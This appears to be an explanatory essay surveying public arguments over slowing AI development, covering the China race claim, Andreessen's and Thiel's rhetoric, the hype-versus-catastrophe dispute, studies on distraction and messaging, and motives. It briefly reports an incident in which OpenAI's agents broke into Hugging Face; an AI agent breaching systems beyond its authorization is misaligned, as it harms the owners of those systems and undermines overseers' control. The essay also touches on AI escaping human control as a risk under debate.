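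Transformer argues that China is not racing toward superintelligence. The country's most comprehensive AI strategy mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and the government has not pooled its computing power for a single effort. This is good evidence that American lobbyists have misdescribed Chinese policy. But a published strategy might omit a secret military program, and China could overtake the United States without setting out to. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that China has spent the year closing the gap. Its government may also face less pressure to slow down. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

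Talk of a race can also help cause one, because it makes each government less likely to trust the other to slow down. The American AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

In an April 2026 survey by Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

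### Murder and the Antichrist

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 contains the harshest version of the argument that delaying AI kills people. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder" (quoted in 404 Media, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*). He counts the lives AI could save but not the lives it might end, which Fortune (2023) asked about. If delaying a cure is murder, so is releasing a dangerous system too early. Murder also requires intent, and people who support a pause to prevent extinction are trying to save lives.

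404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology in general. Fortune doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. These criticisms are partly fair, but a pause could delay medical research whether or not its supporters want that.

Peter Thiel has described opponents of technology in religious terms. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, according to *The Washington Post*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Yudkowsky wants to ban advanced AI, not all science. Thiel's worry about a world state can be stated without the Antichrist, and the religious language makes it harder to discuss. In his story the Antichrist comes to power by promising peace and safety, so a moderate and reassuring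 proposal could look more sinister than an extreme one, and no safeguard against abuse could count in its favor.

Critics of AI doom use religion too. A writer in Arc Digital compares people who expect superintelligence to take over to religious believers, and adds that part of their culture looks like a sex cult. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on whether AI can escape human control. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) more carefully points to earlier fears, such as mass starvation from overpopulation, that did not destroy civilization, but accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. This record is a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict catastrophe, but it is a poor test of extinction predictions because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

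### Russian roulette, pacing and human agency

Opponents of fast development also use loaded comparisons, such as saying that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity. The odds are not absurd, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, close to the mean estimate in the AI Impacts survey. But the comparison leaves out AI's possible benefits, because someone who plays Russian roulette wins nothing except survival and loses nothing by stopping. Neither this comparison nor Bostrom's with surgery helps estimate how much safer a year's delay would make the world.

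"Pacing" became popular in 2026 after employees of the AI companies used it in their letter. Runners who pace themselves still intend to finish, and usually to win, so the word appeals both to people who fear AI and to people who are building it. This may help explain why rival executives could endorse it so quickly. They may have agreed on very little, since a developer could call a two-week wait "pacing" and a campaigner could use the same word for a ten-year one. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence objects to building it at all, and has no reason to be satisfied with building it more slowly. The useful questions for anyone who proposes pacing are how much to slow down, until when, and who decides.

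People who reject the claim that AI is inevitable usually appeal to human agency. A Brookings essay urges journalists and academics to describe AI as the result of choices by companies, governments and the public instead of something that just happens. It also objects that talk of an AI race hides the fact that ordinary people never consented to take part. This is a good argument for giving people a say, but it doesn't settle what they should choose. Companies that replace their staff with AI and voters who want faster development are exercising human agency too.

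### Hype or catastrophe

People who resist AI are divided. Some think catastrophe is the main danger. Others think talk of catastrophe is industry hype that hides the harm AI is already doing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives a detailed version of the second view.

Luccioni and LaCroix start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. They call the panic over AI "inverted" because the heads of AI companies are spreading it themselves, and because its target is an imaginary all-powerful machine instead of a marginal group of people. They think the warnings advertise the companies' products and may lead to licensing rules that hurt smaller competitors. Companies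 can also blame "rogue" AI for their own failures, as Luccioni and LaCroix believe happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They argue that the public meanwhile pays less attention to pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission.

Their best point is that "AI" covers everything from small programs that help detect breast cancer to the largest language models, so people can use the benefits of one kind to defend another. For example, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that the world will burn much more fossil fuel over the next few years but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centers.

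A law can limit training runs above a certain size without defining intelligence, just as the laws Luccioni and LaCroix praise regulate particular uses without defining it. They therefore go too far when they conclude that any policy to govern "AI" must fail because the word has no single meaning.

The charge of moral panic is weaker. A panic is fear out of proportion to the danger, so the charge assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. Some of their evidence that AI is overrated is also out of date, such as a study in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. Many people who fear extinction from AI don't sell it, and Yudkowsky wants to ban it. Even if OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, its agents can still be dangerous.

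Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes left-wing writers, including the author Cory Doctorow, for treating questions about AI's abilities as settled. Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Language models do generate text by predicting what comes next, but this description doesn't show how much they can do.

### Whether fear of extinction is a distraction

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, argued for focusing on AI's present harms and called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". On the right, a columnist in The Spectator Australia also dismisses "sci-fi fantasies" as a distraction from civil rights, but warns against more red tape. People who agree that talk of catastrophe is a distraction may therefore want opposite policies.

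In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms, read about its benefits, or read nothing. The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, which worried participants more than extinction did throughout. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

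*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the finding as a refutation of the distraction claim. The finding does refute a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed supply of worry. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle what happens in institutions. Legislatures have limited time in session, and foundations have limited money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also considered politics and found the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown while people debated extinction. That attention might have grown faster without the debate, so the question about institutions is still open.

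### Policies both camps can support

The two camps can work together without settling this argument. Both can support laws that make developers report dangerous incidents, protect employees who reveal them, and hold companies liable for harm. In focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran for *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six proposals, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

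There is also a theoretical reason to cooperate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can worsen other existential risks. Misinformation, for example, could weaken the governments that would have to respond to an emergency. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly opposes a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms.

Opponents of AI find it harder to cooperate when a company offers concessions. If the company agrees to run a new data center on clean power, keep residents' bills down and pay artists for their work, people who opposed it over those issues should probably accept. But someone who fears superintelligence would gain nothing, because the company would still train the same models. A pause in training new models would address that fear but leave today's surveillance tools and companion chatbots on the market.

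The camps disagree more deeply about open-weight models. People who mainly fear a catastrophe have reason to restrict them, while people who mainly fear the power of a few companies have reason to protect them. The camps could split over strict licensing in the same way.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Each side accuses the other of arguing from self-interest, and both are often right. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies may gain from their own warnings. Friedberg and Andreessen invest in technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then launched a fund to invest in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

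Opponents have interests too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. But money doesn't always predict what an organization will publish, since Brookings receives donations from Google and Microsoft and still published an essay praising Luddites.

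None of this shows who is right. Andreessen could be right that delaying AI would lead to millions of deaths even if saying so makes him richer, and a screenwriter who wants to keep her job could be right that studios will use AI to cut pay. Anyone can check an argument's premises without trusting the person who made it.

A motive matters when people have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer warns that it is. If the developer would give this warning for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, the warning should raise your estimate to 25%. If the developer would give it for 90% of both, because warnings attract investors, your estimate should stay at 10%. It should not fall, so a reader who treats a self-interested warning as evidence of safety is mistaken.

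Motives therefore matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed its security before resuming training. The best remedy is to let outsiders check such claims.

Critics also ask why the companies keep building something they call dangerous. Some executives may not believe their own warnings. Others may believe that less careful people would build the technology if they stopped, a consistent position that also serves their interest in continuing. The theory that warnings are marketing explains executives' speeches better than it explains Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model, although the company's shares rose on the news.

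### What changes people's minds

Campaigners have begun to test which messages work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, recommend talking about everyday harms. However, the method only ranks messages against each other, so even the message that came last may persuade people. A campaign about jobs may also win retraining programs or protection from layoffs instead of a pause on superintelligence.

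A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. In July 2026, Engagious played focus groups a message that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of, and the message became much more persuasive. This was not a controlled experiment, because the firm also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Participants also heard a message in favor of fast development, and most did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy.

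Voters seem to prefer modest praise of AI to sweeping praise. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations without naming the speakers. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. For Altman's more limited claim that AI will speed up science and improve life, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. Agreement was highest, at 60%, for Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. The quotations differ in substance as well as wording, and few people would object to moral discernment.

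A longer discussion can have a large effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The event included a conversation between two sides. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried.

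These studies measured concern about AI or how convincing people found a message, not support for slowing AI. Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether a pause would reduce it.
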